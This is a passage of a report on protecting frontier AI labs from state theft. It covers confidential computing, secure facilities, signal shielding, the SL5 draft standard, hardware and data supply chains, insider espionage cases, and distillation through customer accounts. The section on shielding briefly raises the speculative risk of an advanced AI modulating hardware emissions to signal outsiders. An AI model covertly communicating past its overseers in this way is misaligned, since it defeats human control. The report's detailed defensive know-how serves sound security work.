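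1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The chip uses the key to sign messages, which proves its identity.
2. When the chip starts, it accepts only control software that the manufacturer has signed, and it records a fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and sends it to the lab's key server. This proof of what the chip is running is called attestation.
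4. The key server compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If it matches, the server sends the key that unlocks the weights, in a form that only that chip can use.
5. The chip blocks the rest of the computer from its memory, decrypts the weights and runs the model. It encrypts any protected data that leaves before it lifts the block.

Large models run on many chips at once, so the chips also have to verify each other and encrypt the data they exchange. Egan's *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* lists secure links, memory protection and efficient attestation among the problems that still need work.

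An auditor can test such a system by making a harmless change to the approved software and restarting the chip, after which the key server should refuse to release the key. The auditor can also try to read the chip's memory from an administrator's account on the same computer. The list of approved software needs especially close attention, because anyone who can add a program to it can add one that copies the weights. VentureBeat cites a survey in which 84% of respondents had trouble checking attestations.

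### What current chips leave open

Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked confidential computing as the fourth most important priority in AI security and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights as the eighth. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* gives several reasons why today's products fall short.

Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected area in the computer's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code. If an attacker breaks that protection, the weights on the accelerator may be exposed. The SL5 draft calls for accelerators that control their own protection. Nvidia's newer Rubin generation extends confidential computing across a whole server rack, but wider encryption alone wouldn't remove the dependence on the main processor.

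An intruder might also get approved software to leak the weights. Each operation the chip performs may be harmless on its own, but a particular sequence of them can send out protected data. One possible defence is for the chip to accept operations only in an approved order. Another is to combine operations into larger units that the lab has checked as a whole. The SL5 draft describes both as promising, but it isn't clear whether either would work for training and research.

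Outsiders also have trouble checking the products. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of Nvidia's system, calls it a major step forward and finds that it protects bulk data. However, the system leaves some information about messages between the processor and the accelerator unencrypted, and its proprietary parts are hard to analyse. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* says the biggest problem with using such systems to monitor AI is that the hardware is difficult to audit.

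For a lab worried about states, the most serious gap in confidential computing is that chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* describes work by Daniel Genkin that revealed major weaknesses in secure enclaves, which Nvidia, AMD and Intel all use in their products. Labs often use confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the company that runs the data centre, but that company's technicians can open the servers most easily.

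The SL5 draft calls for chips that detect tampering and can erase their secrets in response. Such features take years to develop, and the task force doesn't know whether suitable chips will be ready in time. For now, even a lab that uses confidential computing has to control physical access to the machines.

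## Military-grade buildings, networks and hardware

Most plans for protecting an AI lab from states borrow the rules governments use to protect their own secret information. In this section, a "military-grade" control is one that comes from those rules. A thick steel door, for example, counts only if it meets the specification for rooms where officials read secret intelligence.

A lab can build to a military-grade specification, but it ordinarily can't get the official approval that goes with it, because government inspectors accredit rooms for holding government secrets. A lab that claims military-grade security may mean only that it followed the specification, or that a government agency checked the result, so an auditor should find out which.

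### Rooms built for secrets

A sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, is a room or building that meets the US rules in ICD 705, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) gives the detailed requirements for building one.

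The SL5 Task Force's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* applies some of these rules to AI labs. The walls, floor and ceiling of a protected area must muffle speech and form one barrier without gaps, so that nobody can climb in above the ceiling tiles. The draft bans windows except where safety codes require them, and those windows must not open.

People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors. Sensors check that nobody has slipped in behind an authorised person, and each person must prove their identity in more than one way, so a borrowed badge isn't enough. At least two authorised people must be inside the protected area at all times, which makes it harder for one insider to tamper with a server unseen.

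Alarms are useful only if guards arrive quickly. ICD 705 allows guards 15 minutes to respond when staff lock secret material in approved containers, and five minutes when the material stays in the open. Staff can't lock away running servers overnight, so a data centre would presumably need the five-minute response. An auditor can test this by setting off an alarm and timing the guards.

The draft also separates Red Zones from Black Zones. A Red Zone is a protected area, and any machine with a network path to protected information has to be in one. Machines in a Black Zone have no such path. If the badge printer in the lobby shares a network switch with the research computers, that breaks the rule, however good the lobby's locks are. The rule also applies to offices, so a researcher in San Francisco can work on the protected network only from a Red Zone, with no phone, wireless headset or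 video calls.

### Leaking signals and tapped cables

Electronic equipment gives off radio waves and disturbs the power supply, and a spy with the right receiver can sometimes recover data from these signals. TEMPEST is the US government's name for this problem and the defences against it, which include metal shielding in the walls, power-line filters, and a ban on wireless devices.

For a lab, TEMPEST probably matters more for protecting encryption keys than for protecting model weights. If a machine leaked one bit per second, a spy next door could collect a 256-bit key in about four minutes, but would need about 500,000 years to collect a 2-terabyte model. A spy who also had an encrypted copy of the weights could use the key to decrypt them.

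The SL5 draft adds a second layer of shielding around the racks that process the most sensitive models. This layer follows a National Security Agency (NSA) specification of 100 decibels, which lets through only one ten-billionth of a signal's power. One reason for it is that an advanced AI model might vary its hardware's emissions to communicate with someone outside. This risk is speculative, and the Task Force hasn't settled whether the racks need the full 100 decibels. An auditor can measure how well a lab's shielding works by putting a transmitter inside it and a receiver outside.

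Spies can also tap the cables between buildings. A protected distribution system is a hardened pipe around the cable, with alarms that go off if someone tampers with it. Ordinary SCIF rules require one only for unencrypted traffic. The SL5 draft requires one for all traffic from the systems that hold weights, even if it is encrypted. This is reasonable because a state could record encrypted traffic now and break the encryption later.

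For links between sites, the draft requires two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. The NSA calls this the "Rule of Two". Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 5% chance of being able to break any given product. If the two products' flaws are independent, the chance that it can break both is only 0.25%. Two identical devices would have the same flaw, so the second would add almost no protection. Products from different suppliers can also share a chip or software, so an auditor should check them for common components.

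### The Pentagon's rules for secret cloud data

The US Department of Defense sorts cloud services into impact levels. According to Knox Systems' *IL5 vs. IL6*, a guide for software companies, Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers classified data up to Secret, which must stay in a dedicated environment that connects only to classified networks. This isolation protects the data from attackers on the internet and from other customers of the same cloud.

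The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online tool for choosing controls, describes IL6 as a combination of FedRAMP's strictest set of controls, the controls for national security systems, a supplement for classified information and some Pentagon additions. When two sets conflict, the one later in that list applies.

The catalogue uses IL6 as the starting point for SL5. Cloud companies already sell services under IL6, so private firms can meet such rules, at least when the government is the customer. But IL6 only covers information classified up to Secret, and it wasn't designed to protect a file that may be worth spending a billion dollars to steal.

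### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force is a non-profit effort that started in March 2025. Its technical group has about 100 people from labs, government and data centre companies. It wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but it isn't aiming for all of them to adopt it. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the group's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, labs should be able to switch on SL5 within three to six months of deciding to.

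The draft's threat model is OC5, the billion-dollar state operations at the top of RAND's scale. The draft is meant mainly for a lab that has almost fully automated its own AI research. The Task Force argues that such a lab would earn more by using its best models for internal research than by selling access to them, so it could afford to disconnect them from the internet. If a lab still earned most of its income from selling access, isolation would cost it far more, and it would have a strong reason to delay.

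The outer layer of the design is the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any outside network. It contains an inner layer of weight enclaves, small isolated networks for the systems that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave must stay within a single facility. AI models can write and run experiments in confined parts of the outer network, where the rules on new code are looser.

The draft calls the SL5 Network air-gapped, but the network can include several data centres and offices joined by encrypted links, which may run for hundreds of miles through places the lab doesn't control. Its isolation therefore depends partly on encryption, and an auditor shouldn't treat the network as equivalent to one that never leaves a single building.

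A web version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has 43 controls in 10 families, written as an overlay on SP 800-53. The first draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and a full standard would also include most of the controls in IL6. A lab could therefore meet all 43 controls and still fall well short of SL5.

The Task Force changed several government rules to suit private companies:

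| Matter | Government practice | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules protect | Classified information | Models and secrets that the lab designates |
| Who approves the building | A government official | The lab's security chief or site security manager |
| Who may enter alone or escort others | People with government clearances | Staff in the lab's own most-vetted group |
| Encryption between sites | Devices certified by the NSA | Two commercial devices from different suppliers |

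The second row is the weakest part of the draft. A security chief who has spent years and a great deal of money on a building is a poor judge of whether it passes. The Task Force lists as an open question whether self-certification gives any meaningful assurance. An outside auditor who has accredited SCIFs would be an obvious improvement, even without government approval.

The draft has no official status, though NIST (2026) put it on the agenda of a workshop on AI data centre security, alongside a RAND standard for SL3. NIST's own work is at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft from July, analyses threats to the computing environment and leaves the building, power, cooling, supply chain and staff to a separate initiative. It uses "AI data center" to mean the computing environment alone, so a lab could truthfully say that it follows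 NIST's advice on AI data centre security even if nobody has assessed the security of its building.

### Training across several sites

Labs may want to spread one training run over several data centres, because a single site may not have enough power or chips. The SL5 draft makes this very difficult, because it bans direct connections between enclaves and has couriers carry large transfers on encrypted drives.

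In ordinary training, each site computes a change to the weights from its share of the data, and the sites combine their changes before the next step. If a step takes 20 seconds and the run lasts 60 days, the sites exchange data 259,200 times. If couriers carry the data once a day, there are only 60 exchanges, so each site has to take 4,320 steps on its own between deliveries. The sites' copies of the model drift apart in that time, and combining them may give a worse model.

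The difficulty is delay rather than volume. If each change is 2 terabytes, one delivery a day is equivalent to a steady connection of 185 megabits per second. A van full of drives could carry a thousand times as much data, but it couldn't make a delivery every 20 seconds.

The Task Force suggests a workaround that it calls speculative, which is to use reinforcement learning with a daily exchange by courier. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Sites could spend much of the day generating and scoring attempts with a day-old copy of the model. This may work for reinforcement learning, but it does little for the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

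Couriers also give thieves a new target. With one central site and two others, a daily exchange takes four deliveries, or 240 over the run. If each delivery has a one in a thousand chance of going missing, the lab has about a 21% chance of losing at least one. A stolen drive should be useless without its key, so the lab must never send the two together.

The rule might prove unnecessary. The Task Force doesn't know whether long-distance links can withstand attack by a state, even with several encryption devices in series, and has asked for evidence. If they can, the sites could exchange data over cables, as they do now. But an intruder who broke the encryption could use a fast link between enclaves to take data out quickly, so the evidence would have to be very good.

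A lab has to choose its sites years before anyone is likely to know whether SL5 training can be split across several of them. One very large site keeps the option of training at SL5. Several medium-sized sites may be easier to supply with power, but the lab might be unable to use them together when it most needs security.

### Checking the hardware

Even a perfectly secure building doesn't protect against chips that someone tampered with before delivery. The SL5 draft warns that an attacker who can alter a chip during manufacture can add a backdoor that bypasses every other defence.

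Before accepting a delivery of AI accelerators, the lab has to test a sample to check that the chips' confidential computing features work as specified. The lab also inspects critical hardware before first use and at intervals afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. Suppliers have to pass the security requirements on to their own subcontractors.

Inspecting a sample of chips works well for finding a design fault, because every chip of that type has it, but works badly against a spy who alters only a few. If a state tampers with ten accelerators out of 100,000 and the lab X-rays 1,000 chosen at random, the lab has only about a 10% chance of picking an altered chip, and then has to recognise the alteration. The lab would do better to control the route from the factory and keep suppliers from knowing which machines will hold model weights.

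Choosing safer suppliers is difficult too. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the policy institute IAPS, says that some components of AI data centres come from China. It recommends that governments map these dependencies and move production to more trusted places. Nevo suggests also mapping shipping routes to find where someone could tamper with a delivery, and keeping a strategic reserve of critical parts. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the Task Force, said in the 2025 talk *Security* that there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States. Labs would therefore have to use parts they don't fully trust and limit the damage a bad one can do, for example by encrypting the data that chips send each other.

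The draft treats training data as another part of the supply chain, because an isolated network still has to take in documents and code from outside, and any of them could carry an attack. New data must wait in a physically separate area while software screens it and people review suspicious items. The Task Force admits that the best available screening isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers. This may be the hardest gap in the draft to close, because more money or stronger physical security won't fix it.

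### What it costs

Secure offices are expensive but affordable for a large lab. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, a trade article from about 2025, puts the average cost at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. Offices for 1,000 researchers, with 200 square feet per person, would cost $70 million to $200 million. The upper figure is close to the estimated cost of training Gemini Ultra.

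Nevo estimates that building full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, but doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of the chips, power and buildings that a lab would need anyway. Without that breakdown, it's unclear whether SL5 adds 5% to the price of a data centre or doubles it.

The loss of speed may matter more to labs than the money. Thiergart thinks the strict separation of information typical of US secrecy programmes would cost the industry too much productivity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, by contrast, make such separation the central principle for protecting research methods. They would also have labs restrict researchers' travel and communication at the top two security levels, and they expect protecting methods to interfere with work more than protecting weights would.

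Both positions are reasonable because they concern different assets. A lab that mainly fears the theft of weights can concentrate on securing the enclaves and let its researchers talk freely. The SL5 draft partly allows for this, since the ICD 705 rules it would apply depend on whether the lab also wants to prevent sabotage and the theft of methods.

Military-grade security also makes recruitment harder. Thiergart said that none of the leading engineers want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. Letting them work from protected offices in a city would avoid the move, but they would still spend their days in a windowless room without their phones. People who can easily get a job at a rival lab may not accept that, so labs have a good reason to adopt such rules together.

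### What a finished building can't gain

A lab can add guards, alarms and encryption devices to an existing data centre fairly quickly. Radio shielding is much harder to add because it has to be continuous. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reported that a new version of ICD 705 requires it in the walls, ceilings and doors, and that many existing SCIFs, perhaps most, would need a complete rebuild. If facilities designed for secrets need rebuilding, an ordinary data centre probably does too. The SL5 draft still cites the 2010 directive and the 2020 specifications, so a lab that follows them could end up with an outdated building.

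Chip security also has to come early, because a manufacturer can't add tamper detection after it finalises the design.

Evidence about the construction itself is even harder to get later. On SCIF projects, technicians with Top Secret clearances watch the builders. Every item that goes inside must first pass an inspection or get advance approval. The Society of American Military Engineers' *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire* describes this as covering everything "from bags of screws to entire air handlers". An auditor who arrives after the walls are closed can test the shielding and search for hidden devices, but can't watch who put what inside. The *SL5 Control Catalog* includes an optional set of controls for labs that distrust their construction firms, which a lab has to choose before the builders arrive.

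To be able to switch on SL5 within six months, a lab therefore has to spend most of the money in advance, possibly on security it never needs. Nevo suggests starting with small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train large ones. These sites would test the technology and, in an emergency, could house a model that proves more dangerous than its developers expected. Thiergart's team is already building mock SL5 data centres with leading labs, according to MATS, a research training programme.

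### Rules made for paper

Secrecy rules arguably suit paper files and small networks better than a building full of AI accelerators. ICD 705's alarm times assume that staff can lock secrets in a container and go home. A data centre also needs far more power and cooling than an office, so its walls need many more openings for cables and pipes, each of which is a potential leak.

A SCIF can be a data centre or fill an entire building, according to Area Development, so the objection goes too far if it means that SCIFs are only reading rooms. The objection is more convincing about what happens inside the network. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review by the Foundation for American Innovation, finds that common standards such as SP 800-53 and ISO 27001 weren't designed for AI training. They mainly cover traffic that enters or leaves a data centre, while most of the traffic in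 a training run passes between accelerators, at speeds that may be too high for ordinary monitoring. The systems that manage the machines are another weak point, because an intruder who controls them can spread through the whole cluster.

The Task Force's reply, in Thiergart's talk, is to adapt government methods where possible and invent new ones where necessary. Its draft takes vestibules and shielding from existing rules, while its weight enclaves and accelerator requirements are designed for AI. The Foundation for American Innovation also recommends building on an existing standard rather than starting again. The reply is weaker on physical security, because the draft hasn't settled how to separate the power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share.

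Comer and Young (2026), researchers at RAND, argue in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited potential. They instead chose a design with custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, very few staff on site and a service that can tolerate delays and interruptions.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) develops a design of this kind for running finished models at SL5. It divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, links that can carry data in only one direction. In 2024 RAND said that SL5 was not yet possible. It now says that proven technology is enough to build such a centre, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND hasn't built one, so the claim is untested. The design also gives up a lot of flexibility because its software is fixed. A lab that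 wants AI models to invent and run new experiments all day would still need something like the Task Force's more flexible but less proven design.

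## State espionage through staff, job applicants and customer accounts

Espionage means getting secrets through people, legitimate access and cover (a false identity or an innocent-looking reason for being somewhere). It can work even against a building made for handling secrets, because the building has to let its staff in. A spy can get past a technical barrier such as a login page without hacking it, by persuading someone to open it or getting a job that comes with a password. Intelligence services also combine espionage with hacking, for example by paying an employee to plug in a device that lets hackers into the network.

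US law defines economic espionage more narrowly, as stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or someone acting for one. Each count carries up to 15 years in prison, compared with 10 for ordinary theft of trade secrets. An engineer who takes files to a private startup abroad can therefore do as much damage as a spy without committing economic espionage.

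### Employees who take secrets

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is the best documented at an AI company because it went to trial. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about Google's AI technology to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

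In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. On 20 August a federal judge threw out part of the verdict (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026), acquitting him of espionage but upholding the theft conviction (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The evidence showed thefts that were "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", but didn't prove that he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing the theft conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Some accounts of the October sanctions against his company still mention the jury's espionage verdict without the acquittal.

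Google lost documents in the best-documented case of "state espionage" at an AI company, although the case does not currently count as espionage in law. Ding, who took the documents, courted the Chinese state by applying to a talent programme run by the city of Shanghai and promising to help China build world-class computing power.

The case also exposes a gap in controls designed for model weights. An outbound limit of 32 kilobits per second could make stealing the weights take a year, but 2,000 pages of plain text, about 6 megabytes, could be sent out in 25 minutes.

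The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announces the indictment of three engineers accused of conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies and of moving confidential data to places including Iran.

### Applicants under false names

A state can also send someone to apply for a job. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors in a securities filing that it had been, and expected to remain, a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Companies list many hypothetical risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but this warning deserves more weight because Anthropic described something that had already happened. The quoted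 sentence does not include the number of applicants, the country involved or whether any of them were hired.

A background check may not catch an applicant who uses someone else's identity. In 2024 the American security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. The applicant had passed four video interviews and a background check, because the identity belonged to a real American. The company noticed only when the new employee's laptop started loading malicious software, which a patient spy would have put off for a year while doing the job well.

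RAND's experts thought a top-priority state operation would very probably get an agent hired. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic's research staff in September 2026, claimed to be 90% sure that Chinese spies worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to an October 2026 report in the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi. No public evidence supports this opinion, but it is plausible. A company with 5,000 employees has a 90% chance of employing at least one spy if each employee has about a 1 in 2,200 chance of being one.

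### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

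Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025 and allegedly planted a recorder. He has pleaded not guilty, and *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his trial will start on 20 January. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the allegations. Before the recorder appeared, Alfozan allegedly used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of executives. Someone also allegedly used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask about building a continuous recorder. On 5 October, he allegedly went into the room where the first recorder had appeared and looked behind the television, and OpenAI's security staff allegedly found a second, similar recorder in his bag.

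The link to a state is much less certain. In a memo asking the court to detain Alfozan, prosecutors described frequent messages from a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), Alfozan replied that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his shares vested. Prosecutors also said that a Saudi military official had booked a flight out of the country for Alfozan's family. According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), the defence answered that the official was a brother-in-law of Alfozan's wife, and that she had left because of a visa problem.

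A job offer from a wealthy person in one's home country is fairly ordinary for an AI engineer, so the messages are weak evidence on their own. Alfozan is charged only with intercepting spoken communications, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. In November his lawyer said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors objected that the lawyer was assuming their investigation was complete, but a judge released Alfozan on a $1 million bond, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

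Whoever planted it, the recorder bypassed nearly every control described so far. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. But people in that room could have explained a research plan aloud in ten minutes, and limits on network traffic don't cover conversations.

### Approaches to executives

Executives know a company's plans and can overrule its security staff, so they are attractive targets too. In November 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, admitted to an extramarital affair. The New York Times reported that US intelligence suspected the woman, a Chinese business executive, of spying for China. Beijing denied the allegation. Nvidia's board opened an inquiry into reports that Huang had been "the target of a foreign intelligence effort", according to *Nvidia opens probe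 into Huang amid reports China spied on him* (2026).

Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia gave no reason, according to Daily Pioneer's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO*. The resignation doesn't confirm the spying, because he may have left for another reason. *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes reports of a second affair, with an executive who reported directly to him, which had increased the calls for him to go. The affair and the resignation are established, but the spying is not, and neither Nvidia nor the US government has publicly said that any secrets were lost.

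The case is still useful for an auditor because a company's rules often don't cover its top executives. A lab that asks engineers to report close foreign contacts should ask its chief executive to do the same, and the chief executive's report should go to the board rather than to someone they can fire.

### How the labs have responded

The Financial Times reported on 24 November 2026 that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". According to Constantin's account of the article, OpenAI also keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff, and its national security advisory council includes a former deputy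 director of the CIA. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that is closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

The closed areas are the more convincing part of this. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) argue that AI companies need tighter control over what employees can access. According to the complaint, Alfozan was already not authorized to enter the executive conference room. If the allegations are true, OpenAI had the right rule, but the door didn't enforce it the way a turnstile does.

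Hiring former intelligence officers is harder to interpret. They know how foreign services recruit, which few engineers do. But Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) connects the rush to hire them with the contracts that AI companies want from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Someone hired for their contacts in Washington may do no security work, so an auditor should ask what each of these people does.

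Labs also depend on warnings from the government, because an intelligence agency may know that a foreign service is targeting a particular company. Military investigators say they are helping companies guard against spies, but some executives complain that the help is often one-sided, according to *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### What an auditor checks

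The auditor starts with vetting and, for a sample of recent hires, checks whether the lab confirmed each person's identity face to face and whether it found the referees' phone numbers itself or used the ones on the application. The lab should also have confirmed that the person who turned up on the first day was the person it interviewed. With the lab's permission, a testing team can send in an applicant with an invented career and see how far they get in the hiring process. The sample should include contractors and temporary staff, because a spy may get past their agencies more easily than the lab itself.

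Hiring checks can't detect someone who becomes a spy later. Ding was already working at Google when he began negotiating with a Chinese startup. Labs therefore need to repeat the checks, ask staff about outside jobs, and compare their answers with public company registers.

Dividing knowledge among staff limits what any one person can give away. An auditor can test this by logging in with the access of a newly hired engineer, which a spy in that job would also have, and searching the company's documents for the training methods of its next model.

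Monitoring is meant to catch what the other measures miss, but nearly all of its alarms will be false. Suppose a lab with 5,000 employees has two spies, and its software flags 90% of spies and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It will flag about 100 honest employees along with the spies, so about 98% of the people it flags will be innocent. The lab should respond to a flag by quietly checking the facts, such as whether a large download was part of someone's work. The auditor can sample old flags and see what the lab did about each.

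The auditor should test separately whether the lab can find recording devices. The auditor can hide a harmless one behind a television and count the days until someone finds it. OpenAI estimated that the real device had been in place for about two days.

Exit procedures usually include a review of what the person recently copied, but Ding's case suggests that these reviews usually cover too short a period. He finished uploading in April 2023 and resigned about eight months later, so a review of his last 90 days would have missed all of the uploads. For people with access to the most sensitive material, a lab should keep records of what they copied throughout their employment and review them when they leave. It can also ask where they are going next, although they may refuse to answer or lie.

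### Five tiers of staff

Applying the strictest checks to everyone would be slow and unpopular, so the SL5 Task Force sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to their access to protected models and critical infrastructure. *Security Architecture Overview*, part of the group's draft standard, describes how the requirements grow from one end of the scale to the other:

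| | Lowest level (SenL-1) | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Baseline checks | Verified interviews with the person and their referees (SenL-4 and SenL-5) |
| Monitoring | Periodic checks | Intensive monitoring of how they use restricted systems |
| Obligations | A standard confidentiality agreement | Special rules for people who hold protected material, and restrictions after they leave |
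| Entry to protected areas | Only with an escort | Without an escort at SenL-5, but with two authorised people present |

SenL-2 to SenL-4 fill in the steps between, and a separate document defines each level in detail.

The approach is sensible because it puts the most intrusive checks on the fewest people. Its weakness is that it ranks people by the access they are supposed to have. An engineer with no access to weights would probably be in a low tier, with light vetting and occasional checks, but could still hide a recorder in a meeting room. A lab that adopts the tiers therefore also has to keep people in the lower ones out of places where others discuss secrets.

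The Task Force calls its tiers the strongest version of government clearances that is feasible in the private sector, but admits that labs may need the government's help to meet the standard its threat model requires.

### What private employers can't do

US laws limit how private employers can screen their staff and restrict them after they leave. Federal law bars most private employers from giving lie-detector tests to applicants or employees. An employer that buys a background check from an outside firm needs the person's written permission, and must show them the report before rejecting them because of it. California voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so a lab in San Francisco can require a former employee to keep its secrets but generally can't stop them from working for a rival. The draft's restrictions on people who leave would have to comply with California's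 rule.

Employers also can't generally reject people for their national origin. They can't turn away citizens, refugees, people with asylum or most permanent residents because of their citizenship status either, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. (Export rules, which can restrict what some foreign staff may see, complicate this.)

A case like OpenAI's nevertheless makes it easy to suspect people because of their nationality. Two days after the complaint became public, a political blog published *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026). The US government has made this mistake before, with the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. The department dropped it after several prosecutions collapsed and critics said it had cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese origin.

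A state can more easily threaten someone whose parents live within its reach, so some employees face more pressure than others. But suppose that 1 in 2,000 foreign employees is a spy, compared with 1 in 10,000 citizens. Foreign staff would then be five times as likely to be spies, but 1,999 out of every 2,000 would still be innocent. A lab that watched only them would annoy a large part of its research staff, and a competent intelligence service would respond by recruiting a citizen.

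A lab that screened staff by nationality would also lose its best source of warnings. An engineer who gets a strange offer, or a call about their parents, is much more likely to tell the security team if they expect help rather than an investigation. A better policy is to ask everyone in a sensitive job the same questions about debts, outside work and pressure on their families, regardless of nationality.

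Monitoring staff can damage trust in another way. Programmes that look for insider threats often treat anger at the company as a warning sign, but employees who think their lab is being reckless are angry too, and some of them have good reasons to speak out. If the team that looks for spies can also see who has talked to regulators or a safety hotline, people will stop using those channels. An auditor should check that the team has no access to that information.

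### Distillation: copying a model through its customers' door

A competitor can also copy a model's abilities by becoming a customer. In distillation, the competitor writes many questions on the skills it wants, collects the model's answers, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model on the good ones. Labs also distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

*US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint warning about this in September 2026. According to eSecurity Planet, the agencies accused six Chinese firms of targeting Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, the main models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

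Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*, which covers Anthropic's threat report from the same month, puts one campaign at 151 million queries and links it to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Rough arithmetic shows why a campaign of that size is attractive and hard to spot. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, the total would be 151 billion tokens, which would cost about $2.3 million at $15 per million. That is a small fraction of the $78 million estimated for training GPT-4, though the buyer would still have to train its own model on the answers. Over 100 days, the answers would make up about 0.15% of the output of a service that produces a trillion tokens a day. If the queries were spread over 10,000 accounts, each account would send about 150 a day, which a busy programmer could easily do.

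When a distiller spreads its questions across many accounts, no single account would look strange, so the lab has to find what the accounts have in common, such as payment details, working hours or near-identical questions. To test this, an auditor can have testers open a few hundred accounts under agreed false names, send the kind of questions a distiller would send, and measure how much they collect before the lab closes the accounts.

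Customers, like job applicants, can hide who they are. In another case from the threat report, a user posed as a supplier to the American defence industry while using Claude to write a specification for an anti-torpedo system and a proposal of more than 200 pages. Anthropic believes the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer. The user wanted the model's help rather than its secrets, but a lab that can't identify such a customer will probably also miss one trying to distill its model.

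Stricter identity checks would help, but every honest customer would have to go through them, and a determined state can still supply convincing documents or buy access through a company in a third country. Hiding a model's reasoning from customers helps only as long as it stays hidden, and the flaw that Xint's researchers found at OpenAI was in compaction, an ordinary feature that shortens long conversations.

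### Is a lab with open accounts secure?

A lab that protected its weights perfectly but let anyone open an account under any name would still be vulnerable to other forms of espionage. A foreign company could use false identities to obtain abilities that the lab had tried to withhold from it.

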